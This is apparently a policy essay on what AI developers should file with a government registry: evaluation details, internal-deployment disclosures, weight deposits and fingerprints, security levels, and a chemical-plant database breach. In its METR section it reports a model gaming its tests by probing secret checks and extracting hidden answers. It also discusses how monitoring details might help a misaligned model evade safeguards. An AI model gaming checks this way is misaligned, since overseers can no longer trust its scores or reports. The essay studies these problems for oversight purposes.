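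Some in the industry would prefer private evaluators. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted independent firms that check companies' safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit group, asks what role this leaves for government testing. The government should probably test what private firms can't, especially where the work needs classified knowledge. It could also repeat a sample of the firms' own tests. A developer can limit a private firm's access or drop the firm after an unwelcome result, but it couldn't do either to a government laboratory with legal powers.

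David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, would slow the release of new models. A 30-day limit partly answers this objection. Testers could also start on an unfinished version and spend the final weeks on whatever had changed, though late training can alter a model substantially.

There is still no standard way to measure how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight, according to Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests and who spoke to AP. More money won't immediately solve this, because a government laboratory with the code, the weights and enough staff would still have to decide what an agent should attempt, which of its actions to record and what to count as a failure.

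## How much evaluation detail an overseer needs

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide what to count as a failure when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

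GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's result for the model depended on how it scored the cheating.

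| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, so the interval for that estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

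Suppose a registry recorded only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer points out, that figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Mythos model, so an official might see no reason to look further. If the developer had counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would appear to be far ahead of both. Whether a law requiring a review above 24 hours applied to the model would depend on the scoring rule, and the official couldn't tell from the number which rule the developer had used.

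To make sense of the figure, the official would also need:

- the name and version of the test, the number of tasks, and the range within which its results are reliable;
- the scoring rule, including what counts as cheating and how the testers look for it;
- the number of attempts that involved cheating, and the tasks in which it happened;
- the result under each reasonable scoring rule, with its confidence interval;
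- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts, task instructions and supporting software, since METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats;
- the testers' own opinion of whether the result is reliable.

All this might fit on two pages, and METR published a good part of it. But the test couldn't show how capable the model was. METR used the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models. An overseer should ask for results from several tests, since any one of them may fail in a way nobody expected.

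### From a conclusion to the test questions

A developer can describe an evaluation at seven levels of detail. Each level helps officials with a different decision, and the later ones are generally more dangerous to release.

| Level of detail | Decision it supports | Harm if it became public | Suitable tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, such as "below our threshold" | Whether the developer has considered this danger | Usually very little | Public |
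| Score | Whether to look more closely at the model | A high score may attract people who want to misuse it | Public, with exceptions |
| Method and scoring rule | Whether the score supports the conclusion | A full account may describe a possible attack | Outline public, the rest confidential |
| Effort to bring out the model's full ability | Whether a low score reflects the model or weak testing | Users may learn how to get dangerous help | Summary public, the rest confidential |
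| Results task by task | Whether an average hides a dangerous skill or a faulty test | Readers learn which harmful tasks the model can do | Confidential |
| Transcripts of attempts | Whether a success or failure was genuine | May contain a working attack or a way past safeguards | Restricted, or held by the developer |
| Test questions and answers | Whether the test is any good, and whether to repeat it | Models may learn the answers | Restricted |

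A conclusion is more useful if the developer decides before testing which result would change it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) include this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that they developed in consultation with 23 experts. If a company announces that a score of 60 per cent would be alarming and its model then scores 65, the company can't quietly move the threshold to 70.

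The score also depends on the test's format. McCaslin and colleagues mention a biology test that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A model that guessed every answer would score about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options but almost nothing on an open-ended one. An official who didn't know about the change might compare scores from the two versions and wrongly conclude that a newer model was less capable than an older one.

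Testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". It includes giving the model tools, trying different prompts, allowing more attempts and sometimes training it further. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but over twenty independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. A criminal could make twenty attempts, so officials need to know how many the tester allowed.

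Developers disagree about publishing these details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) reflects discussions among the leading developers in this industry group. It recommends sharing elicitation details only within trusted networks, which include government agencies, researchers and other developers. Many of the experts involved wanted to publish them, but there wasn't enough agreement. One compromise was to publish the number of hours testers spent. That is better than nothing, but a hundred hours of poor testing could still miss an ability that a skilled tester would find in one hour.

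Results for each task can show a danger that the average hides. For example, two models might each complete twenty of fifty hacking exercises, but one might solve the twenty easiest while the other breaks into several well-defended networks. Officials could also use these results to recalculate the score under another rule, as METR did, if the developer had marked which attempts involved cheating. They could do this without knowing the exact questions if the developer gave each task a number and a general description.

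Officials need transcripts when they doubt a result. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have been hard to discover from its scores, because a stolen answer and an honest one can both pass. But officials don't need every transcript, since the full set might run to many thousands of pages. A random sample like the one in the EU's Model Report should be enough for routine oversight, provided officials have the power to inspect the rest.

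The right tier can also depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum would normally publish the names of the models a study tested, but not if this would direct people to a model with a dangerous weakness. Information about a weakness could become more widely available once the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. A registry could likewise give each restricted filing a date on which someone must decide whether to keep it restricted.

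Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should generally disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, and could keep most details private when it has one. This is sensible, since a detailed account of what a model can't do is less useful to a criminal. But the omission may reveal the result. If a company published ten pages of biology results on each earlier model and one line on its newest, readers could guess that the newest had shown a dangerous ability. Officials should receive the full details in both cases, because they need them most when the public can't see them.

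McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of a public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government testing institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers wouldn't learn which virus a test question concerned, but they would know that an expert had seen the question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found room for improvement in every model report it compared with the standard. Examples of test material and detailed elicitation conditions were among the less developed parts in all of them.

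McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the developer's interpretation. A company could meet every requirement by clearly describing a test that was much too easy, though an official who read the description would have a fair chance of noticing.

### The seven items in the proposed registry

McKernon and colleagues propose a list of what developers might file about evaluations they have already conducted:

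1. which types of evaluation they ran: capability, safety, security or alignment;
2. a brief description of the method for each, including any standard or custom-made tests;
3. the main performance metrics, with overall scores and finer breakdowns where available;
4. results for each individual test item, where possible;
5. a summary of attempts to make the model misbehave, including any that got past its safeguards;
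6. the safety and security risks they found, and how they propose to reduce them;
7. any differences they found between the model's behaviour and its intended goals.

This list would require much more than a score, which is surprisingly demanding for a registry meant to collect as little as possible. If a developer filed results for each test item, officials could check the average and look for unusual patterns. Developers would also have to disclose successful attacks on their safeguards, which are among the most useful results for an overseer and the most dangerous if leaked.

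But it doesn't cover elicitation, the exact version of the model or the uncertainty of the results. A developer could accurately report a low score from a single attempt without saying that it made only one. The EU's Model Report covers elicitation, and the registry could adopt the same requirement with little extra work for developers, since a developer that ran the test must know how it did so.

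The words "where possible" also give developers considerable freedom. Sometimes a developer will have a good reason not to provide individual results, for example if an outside tester owns the questions. The developer should then have to explain the omission and say who holds the results. Otherwise, officials might not find out until an emergency that nobody kept them.

McKernon and colleagues hesitate to require particular tests because the public might think a model is safe after it passes tests too crude to show this. They would accept tests for specific known threats as a first check. A registry could reduce this risk by recording what each test didn't cover. It would be more accurate, though less comforting, to report that "the model did not help with known toxins in our test" than that "the model passed our chemical safety test".

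### Who should receive the results

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, argues that some results should go to other developers and independent experts as well as to the government. The government would receive everything, including how a developer builds and deploys its models. The others would get information on risks, incidents and safety measures, but not on training methods or future products.

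| Subject | Government only | Government, other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The locations of data centres used for training | Evidence that a model can find software flaws and turn them into attacks |
| Biosecurity | Tests of scientific skills, such as designing experiments | Tests of whether a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen |

Biosecurity is the clearest example. A competitor could profit from knowing how well a model designs ordinary experiments, but it needs to know whether the model can help with pathogens so that it can check its own models. If one company finds that a new training method gives models this ability, the others may be weeks away from making the same mistake.

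Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues hope this condition would encourage companies to join and prevent others from benefiting without contributing. It might also exclude the companies that most need help, because a new developer with little experience of safety testing might have nothing to contribute, yet its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's. The government could send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve the detailed reports for those who take part.

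The proposal protects trade secrets better than hazardous information. Only the government would see a company's training methods, but competitors and outside experts would also see evidence of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum would keep specific weaknesses much more private. The two approaches could be combined if developers shared the finding but not how to reproduce it. For example, a developer could usefully warn others that its model can help with a particular step, and that they should test theirs, without sharing the prompt that worked.

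Kolt and colleagues also expect recipients to have strong information security, and they expect experts to know a field that officials don't know well enough. Within government, a cybersecurity agency might receive results on hacking and a biosecurity agency those on pathogens, so no single office needs to see everything. This would limit the damage from a leak, though someone would still have to notice if a model had moderately worrying results in both fields.

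The reports that competitors and experts see could omit the developer's name to protect its reputation. The government would still know the name. Readers might still guess the company, as with the anonymised reports that DIGIT must write, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company's tests could reveal its identity.

Companies may also worry that a report will lead to a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest laws that protect developers from liability arising from their participation. Such a law should protect reporting without excusing the harm that the report describes. Otherwise, a reckless company could escape responsibility by reporting the harm before anyone sued.

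### Models that companies use internally

Kolt and colleagues leave open exactly when developers should report. The timing matters particularly for models a company uses for its own work, because there may be no release date to serve as a deadline. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to report about these models and how often.

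They consider a model "internally deployed" if a company uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, safety tests or maintaining the systems that train new models, even if the model is also available to the public. This definition is useful because a chatbot that answers customers' questions can do different damage when it has permission to change the company's training software.

| Category | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
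|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: test scores, links to public models, share of computing used | Outsiders can notice sudden progress | Competitors learn a company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first, and publish general figures later |
| Usage: tasks, time without supervision, human review | Outsiders can judge how serious an accident might be | The company reveals its working methods or attracts criticism | Publish a summary, and share details with trusted outsiders |
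| Safety mitigations: monitoring, stress tests, signs of misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | An attacker or a misaligned model may learn how to avoid the safeguards | Describe safeguards generally in public, and send details through secure channels |
| Governance: banned uses, staff access, ways to raise concerns | Outsiders can see whether responsible people are in charge | The company looks careless, or avoids examining its own practices | Publish a summary, and keep the detailed review confidential |

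Capability reports might include the share of a company's internal AI use that goes to these models. If that share rose from 20 to 70 per cent in three months, officials would have reason to ask whether the company was automating its research. But if competitors saw these figures, they might rush to catch up. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing general figures, or giving the exact ones only to regulators or outsiders who have promised confidentiality.

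Developers can usually describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour in public without revealing a specific weakness. Publishing an exact description of a monitoring system meant to catch misbehaviour is more dangerous, partly because a future model might be trained on the description and learn what the system misses. Outside experts still need to see it. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

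Confidentiality can't entirely solve the problem of embarrassment. A company may not want regulators to know that its safeguards are poor, even if the public never finds out. Charnock and colleagues think companies should accept this because early discovery helps them avoid more serious incidents. That is true of a company that plans for the long term, but a manager with a deadline next week may be tempted to leave the test until afterwards.

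To limit the burden, they would start with four disclosures:

- what worrying behaviour the company looks for, and what it plans to do if it finds any;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- which safety measures apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Answers to these questions would greatly improve the quarterly summaries that New York requires. A company whose assessment consisted of a single meeting would struggle to answer the last one. The answers would also let DIGIT compare companies. If experts reviewed 90 per cent of changes at one developer and 5 per cent at another, an official would know to contact the second developer first.

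Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. It is hard to decide which changes count as significant. They mention a proposal to require a new report whenever a change invalidates the company's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough to use. Each report's length would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a company whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous report.

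They admit that officials may be unable to verify any of this without access to the models and the systems around them, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because the written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, because a record exposes a false statement only if someone later discovers the truth, and outsiders have fewer chances to do that with an internal model than with one they can use.

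### Why even harmless test questions need strict storage

One of the scores that Charnock and colleagues would collect comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can change real software. OpenAI recommended this test in February 2026 after concluding that an earlier one, SWE-bench Verified, no longer worked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

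SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. The original programmers' solutions are also public, so AI developers can easily include them in training data by accident. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, with up to fifteen turns on each problem.

All three models had been exposed to at least some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them by mistake, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, and its staff reviewed the examples it published.

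OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and the company judged 59.4 per cent of the problems to have serious flaws. One problem required a function with a particular name that the instructions didn't mention, so a programmer could write a good solution and fail, while a model that remembered the original solution could pass.

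That percentage applies only to the 138 difficult problems, but it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500 on the test. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. An official who saw only the scores might have mistaken memorised solutions for an improvement in programming.

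If the questions in a test for dangerous abilities are exposed, the results could mislead officials in either direction. A model that had memorised the answers to a biology test might look more dangerous than it was. More worryingly, a developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse exactly those and then report an excellent safety result. The government should therefore keep its own questions secret from the developers whose models it tests.

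Leaking a test question can make the test less valid, even if the question is about repairing an ordinary website and nobody could use it to cause harm. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, treats damage to a test's validity as a reason to withhold details, along with misuse. Transcripts usually contain the questions, so a registry that keeps the questions in a restricted system should keep the transcripts there too.

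A leak of test questions is also difficult to undo. A developer can repair a weakness that a stolen transcript reveals, but officials can't know which models have already learned a stolen question. They would have to write new questions, which is slow. OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and having experts write new questions privately. Test designers can also add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. This helps prevent accidental exposure, but it relies on every developer to check, and a dishonest developer could use the string to find the answers.

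When evaluation details are secret, fewer people can notice that a test is faulty. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro a few months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Frontier models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of the latest score must have come from broken ones, some of which accepted incomplete solutions.

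OpenAI found the faults by examining the instructions, the models' attempts and the checks used to determine whether an attempt passed. It then had five engineers review each flagged task. An official with only the scores couldn't have done this, and outside researchers couldn't do it for a test the government kept secret. An authority that relies on secret questions should therefore pay independent specialists to review them before it uses the results. It could also publish old questions after replacing them, as examination boards do with past papers, so that outsiders can judge how good its tests have been.

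## Whether to hand over weights and security details

A developer can't take back stolen weights the way a government can replace leaked test questions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A law can require developers to hand over the weights themselves, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. Less dangerous options are to require a fingerprint of the weights (a short code computed from the file), access to the model running on the developer's machines, or a description of how the developer protects the weights.

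| What the law demands | What officials could find out | What they still wouldn't know | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves in any test, including after retraining | How it behaves with the developer's own filters, tools and instructions | Anyone with suitable computers could run the model |
| Fingerprint | Whether a file is the one the developer registered | Anything about what the model does | Very little |
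| Access to the running model | How it behaves in the tests they run | Whether customers receive the same version | Misuse until the developer cuts off access |
| Description of protections | Which attackers the developer is trying to keep out, and how | Whether the protections work | Small for a summary, serious for a detailed plan |

Hadfield and colleagues want even a registry without weights to be highly secure, because hackers may try to steal the descriptions in it.

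### The case for a deposit

If officials had their own copy of a model, they could test it without showing the developer their questions or asking for more time. They could retrain it to see how quickly its refusals disappeared. They could also retest it as testers find better ways to bring out a model's abilities, which might reveal dangers that earlier tests missed.

A deposit would also preserve evidence. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in March, and its developer retrains it in April. Investigators who test the April version may find nothing wrong. With the March weights they could try to reproduce the attack, though they would also need the agent's instructions, tools and logs. They might have to try many times, because a model doesn't always do the same thing when given the same instructions.

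Supporters can also argue that customers need protection if a developer goes bankrupt. Companies that depend on ordinary software sometimes arrange for a third party to hold the source code and release it to them if the supplier fails. A hospital might want the same for a model it uses every day. But the weights alone wouldn't keep the service going, since someone would have to supply the computers, the surrounding software and the staff. Customers could also pay a specialist company to hold the weights, so this is a weak reason for a regulator to hold them.

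### The case against a second copy

RAND warns that thieves can still steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. It recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. A compulsory deposit would instead add a copy outside those systems.

Some invented figures show how much risk a second copy could add. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 3 per cent chance of stealing them from a government office. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies survive the year is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

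1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94 per cent

The deposit would more than double the yearly risk of theft. Over ten years, the chance of a theft would rise from about 18 to about 40 per cent. The assumption of independence doesn't matter much here, because the yearly risk would be between 3 and 5 per cent even without it. The risk might fall towards 3 per cent if a thief who got into one place could usually get into the other.

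The result depends far more on how well the government protects its copy. If that copy's yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the total would be only about 2.1 per cent. Supporters of a deposit therefore need to show that the office would be much more secure than the developer.

Moving the weights also creates a risk of theft. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2.1 terabytes. A thief could copy that in 28 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer's equipment physically limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 24 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing it.

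*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, makes such a limit one of its main protections. It would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and allow larger transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. A deposit law would require a developer to send out the whole file that these protections are meant to keep in, possibly again for every new version.

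Storing 2.1 terabytes is cheap, but running the model isn't. If each AI chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, the office would need at least 27 chips to hold the weights, and more to do useful work. It would also need engineers who could run the model properly, or it might underestimate what the model can do. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a billion tokens of testing would cost under $5,000, so officials would probably spend less using the developer's machines than buying their own.

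Developers would also lose control of trade secrets. RAND notes that someone might be able to work out a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. And officials with a private copy could use the model for purposes other than testing, without the developer's knowledge.

A law could get most of the benefits of a deposit by requiring developers to preserve each released version for several years. The preserved copy would add some risk, but the developer could keep it offline and guard it as closely as its other weights. Officials would need to be sure that the developer hadn't altered the copy.

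### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint lets officials check the preserved weights without storing them.

1. On the day of release, the developer makes a final copy of the weights and runs it through SHA-256, a public method that turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code.
2. The developer files the code with the registry, along with the model's version and the date. Large models usually fill many files, so the developer also records their order.
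3. The developer keeps the weights in its own secure storage.
4. Months or years later, an inspector runs SHA-256 on the stored weights and compares the new code with the one in the registry.

If the codes match, the inspector can be confident that the developer has kept exactly the file it registered. Changing even one parameter would produce a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code.

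The weights in the example above are about 66 billion times as large as their fingerprint. Nobody could reconstruct the model from a 32-byte fingerprint, so a registry could hold fingerprints for every frontier model with almost no danger. One small reason to keep the fingerprints confidential is that a buyer of stolen weights could use a public one to check that the weights were genuine. The authority could also use a fingerprint this way to identify a leaked model.

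The inspector can't rely on the developer's computer, because a dishonest developer could program it to display the registered code regardless of which file it was reading. But an honest developer would have good reason not to let an inspector connect a laptop to its most valuable secret. The two could agree on a simple device that both examine beforehand and that stays in the building afterwards.

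A fingerprint match proves only that two files are identical. It doesn't show that the model is safe, that the developer tested it properly or that customers were using it, since a developer could register one version and run another. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model, which can greatly change how it behaves.

A mismatch is hard to interpret too. Every round of retraining changes the fingerprint, whether it corrects a spelling habit or teaches the model to write attack software. Developers also compress weights to make models cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but leaves the model's behaviour much the same. Developers would therefore have to file a new fingerprint and a short explanation for each version they release.

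A fingerprint may be most useful when filed with a test result. If a developer reports that its model failed a biology test, the filing should include the fingerprint of the version it tested. An official could then check whether the developer later released that version or a different one.

### Testing a model without taking a copy

EU law already lets the Commission examine a model on the developer's machines. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, developers should give evaluators the access each test requires, which may include the model version with the fewest safety measures, its written reasoning, and its activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. Gradients show how small changes to the weights would change its output. The chapter suggests giving evaluators at least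 20 business days for most tests.

Deep access would be enough for most of what officials might do with a deposit. To test how easily a thief could remove the model's refusals, for example, an evaluator could send the developer some training examples and ask it to retrain the model on them. But deep access also has risks, since someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can train an imitation. The chapter therefore tells developers to consider security when they decide how to provide access.

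Remote access also leaves evaluators unsure which model they are testing. A developer might connect them to a safer version, deliberately or by mistake. Researchers hope to solve this with trusted execution environments, which are areas of a computer's hardware where the machine's owner can't normally read or alter what happens. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.

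In one such test, the developer could encrypt the weights, the evaluator could encrypt the questions, and both could load their files into the sealed area. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the testing program and gives the fingerprint of the weights. Each side checks the statement before releasing the key to its own file. The program then runs the test and outputs only the results that both sides agreed to share. The evaluator can compare the fingerprint with the one in the registry to confirm which model it tested, without having a copy of the weights or showing the developer the questions.

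*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments to make safety benchmark results verifiable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies similar methods to public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. It describes a Microsoft service that already runs language models in a sealed environment. The service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions, and outsiders can verify this policy. The paper concludes that running models in this way is becoming feasible. The technology has improved quickly, since RAND considered it promising but not ready for production in mid-2024.

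Secure hardware still isn't good enough to settle a dispute between a government and a determined developer. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks, and a developer under inspection has every opportunity to attempt one because it owns the building and the machines. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections also depend on a separate processor. A program might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them could extract alone. Better hardware takes years to develop, so governments that want to rely on it should tell chip makers soon what inspectors will need.

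Sealed hardware also can't stop an inspector from learning secrets by looking around. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. An inspector who came to check a fingerprint could learn a valuable training method. Inspectors should therefore see source code only when they need it to answer their question, and it would also be reasonable to bar them from joining a competitor for a year or two.

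### Five levels of security

Officials who leave the weights with developers need to know how well developers protect them. The most common terms for describing this protection come from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The study defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably keep out, and gives examples of the protections each level needs.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections |
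|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login and access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
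| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in everyday use |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

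Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, shares authors with the 2024 study and proposes a national effort to reach the same level. A registry would have good reason to doubt a developer that reported SL5 today.

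Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the levels' goals but not the specific measures listed for them. It adds a "Security Level 2+", with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and recommends this for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

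Google can accept less security than these recommendations call for if it judges this adequate, for example because its protections match those of other companies with similar models. If every company reasoned this way, they could all end up with the security of the least careful one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, welcomes the higher standard but criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

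The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness. Developers who sign it choose which attackers their security should stop, though they must take their models' abilities into account. They say in the Model Report how far their measures follow recognised guidance, such as the 2024 study. Any outside security reviews attached to the report are valuable because they can show whether a developer has met the goal it set for itself.

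According to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, developers were sometimes still keeping weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would break one of the basic rules for SL2.

### What developers should file about security

In their registry proposal, McKernon and colleagues ask developers to describe their security, including how they protect any personal information used in training. They want governments to adopt a common framework for judging these descriptions, and mention the 2024 security levels as one possibility. The study that defined those levels warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A registry could still ask all developers to state their security goals in the same terms, and let them choose different measures if they explain why those work as well.

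McKernon and colleagues expect that officials would then need their own cybersecurity specialists or outside auditors to check the answer, which would be expensive. They also worry about smaller developers that don't yet have full-time security teams.

An outside reviewer can solve part of the problem by reading the sensitive plans at the developer's offices and giving the registry a signed conclusion. This kind of attestation, made by a person rather than a chip, is only as good as the review behind it. If a filing said only "SL3, independently confirmed", officials could not tell whether the reviewer had spent two months trying to break in or one afternoon reading policies. The registry should therefore collect a few facts that show how thorough the review was but would be of limited use to a thief.

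| Subject | What the developer could file | What should stay with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The level it aims for, and whether it has reached it | Its analysis of how each kind of attacker might get in |
| Copies | How many copies of the weights exist, and at how many sites | Addresses and the names of devices |
| Network | Whether the weights are on an isolated network | Network plans and equipment settings |
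| People | How many people can read the weights directly | Their names and working hours |
| Outside review | Who did it, when, for how long and what they examined | The full report and the methods of attack |
| Weaknesses | How many serious ones remain, and the deadline for fixing them | A description of each weakness |

Developers should be able to produce most of these figures easily. Those who follow the Code of Practice, for instance, already keep an internal record of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The number of people with direct access would be especially revealing. Some experts in the 2024 study thought weights could be secure only if this number fell to the low tens, although others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A developer that reported 400 people would at least have to explain why it needed so many.

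Officials will sometimes need the details. If a developer reports three serious weaknesses in January and the same three in July, an inspector should be able to visit and read about them. The inspector could record whether the developer's explanation was convincing without taking a copy of the list.

The shorter filing still needs protection, because a thief who saw that one developer was aiming for SL4 and another had barely reached SL2 would know which to target first. The registry could publish whether each developer had an outside review in the past year and keep the levels, counts and deadlines confidential.

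## What breaches of government databases show

In January 2024, someone broke into a device connected to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where the US government had for years kept security plans for chemical plants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job includes defending government networks, ran the system. It is the closest parallel to an AI registry that collects security details, because the law required companies to file the plans.

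### Security plans for chemical plants

Any facility that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report its address, how much it held and how it stored the chemicals. High-risk facilities also had to file an analysis of their weaknesses and a plan to address them, which could describe fences, locks, alarms and protection against hackers. Another part of the system held personal details of people the government checked for terrorist links before they entered sensitive areas. Anyone who copied all this data could have searched it for plants with dangerous chemicals and poor alarms.

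CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* traces the intrusion to an Ivanti remote-access device. The intruder installed a webshell, a program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January, three days after the intrusion began, and immediately took the system offline. Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had got past the device or copied any data.

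CISA had also encrypted the filings and kept the keys where the intruder couldn't reach them. This was probably as important as noticing quickly, since two days is plenty of time to copy many documents. "No evidence" of theft doesn't prove that nothing was taken, but even a thief who had copied the encrypted files would have had trouble reading them.

The warning to companies was much slower. CISA (2024) dated its notification letter 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion, so a plant manager who relied on the letter would have had no reason to improve security before then. CISA had never collected the addresses of the people it had vetted, so it asked their employers to tell them. Collecting less information limits the damage from a leak but can make it harder to warn the victims. An AI registry could avoid this problem fairly easily, since it would need only a few emergency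 contacts for each developer.

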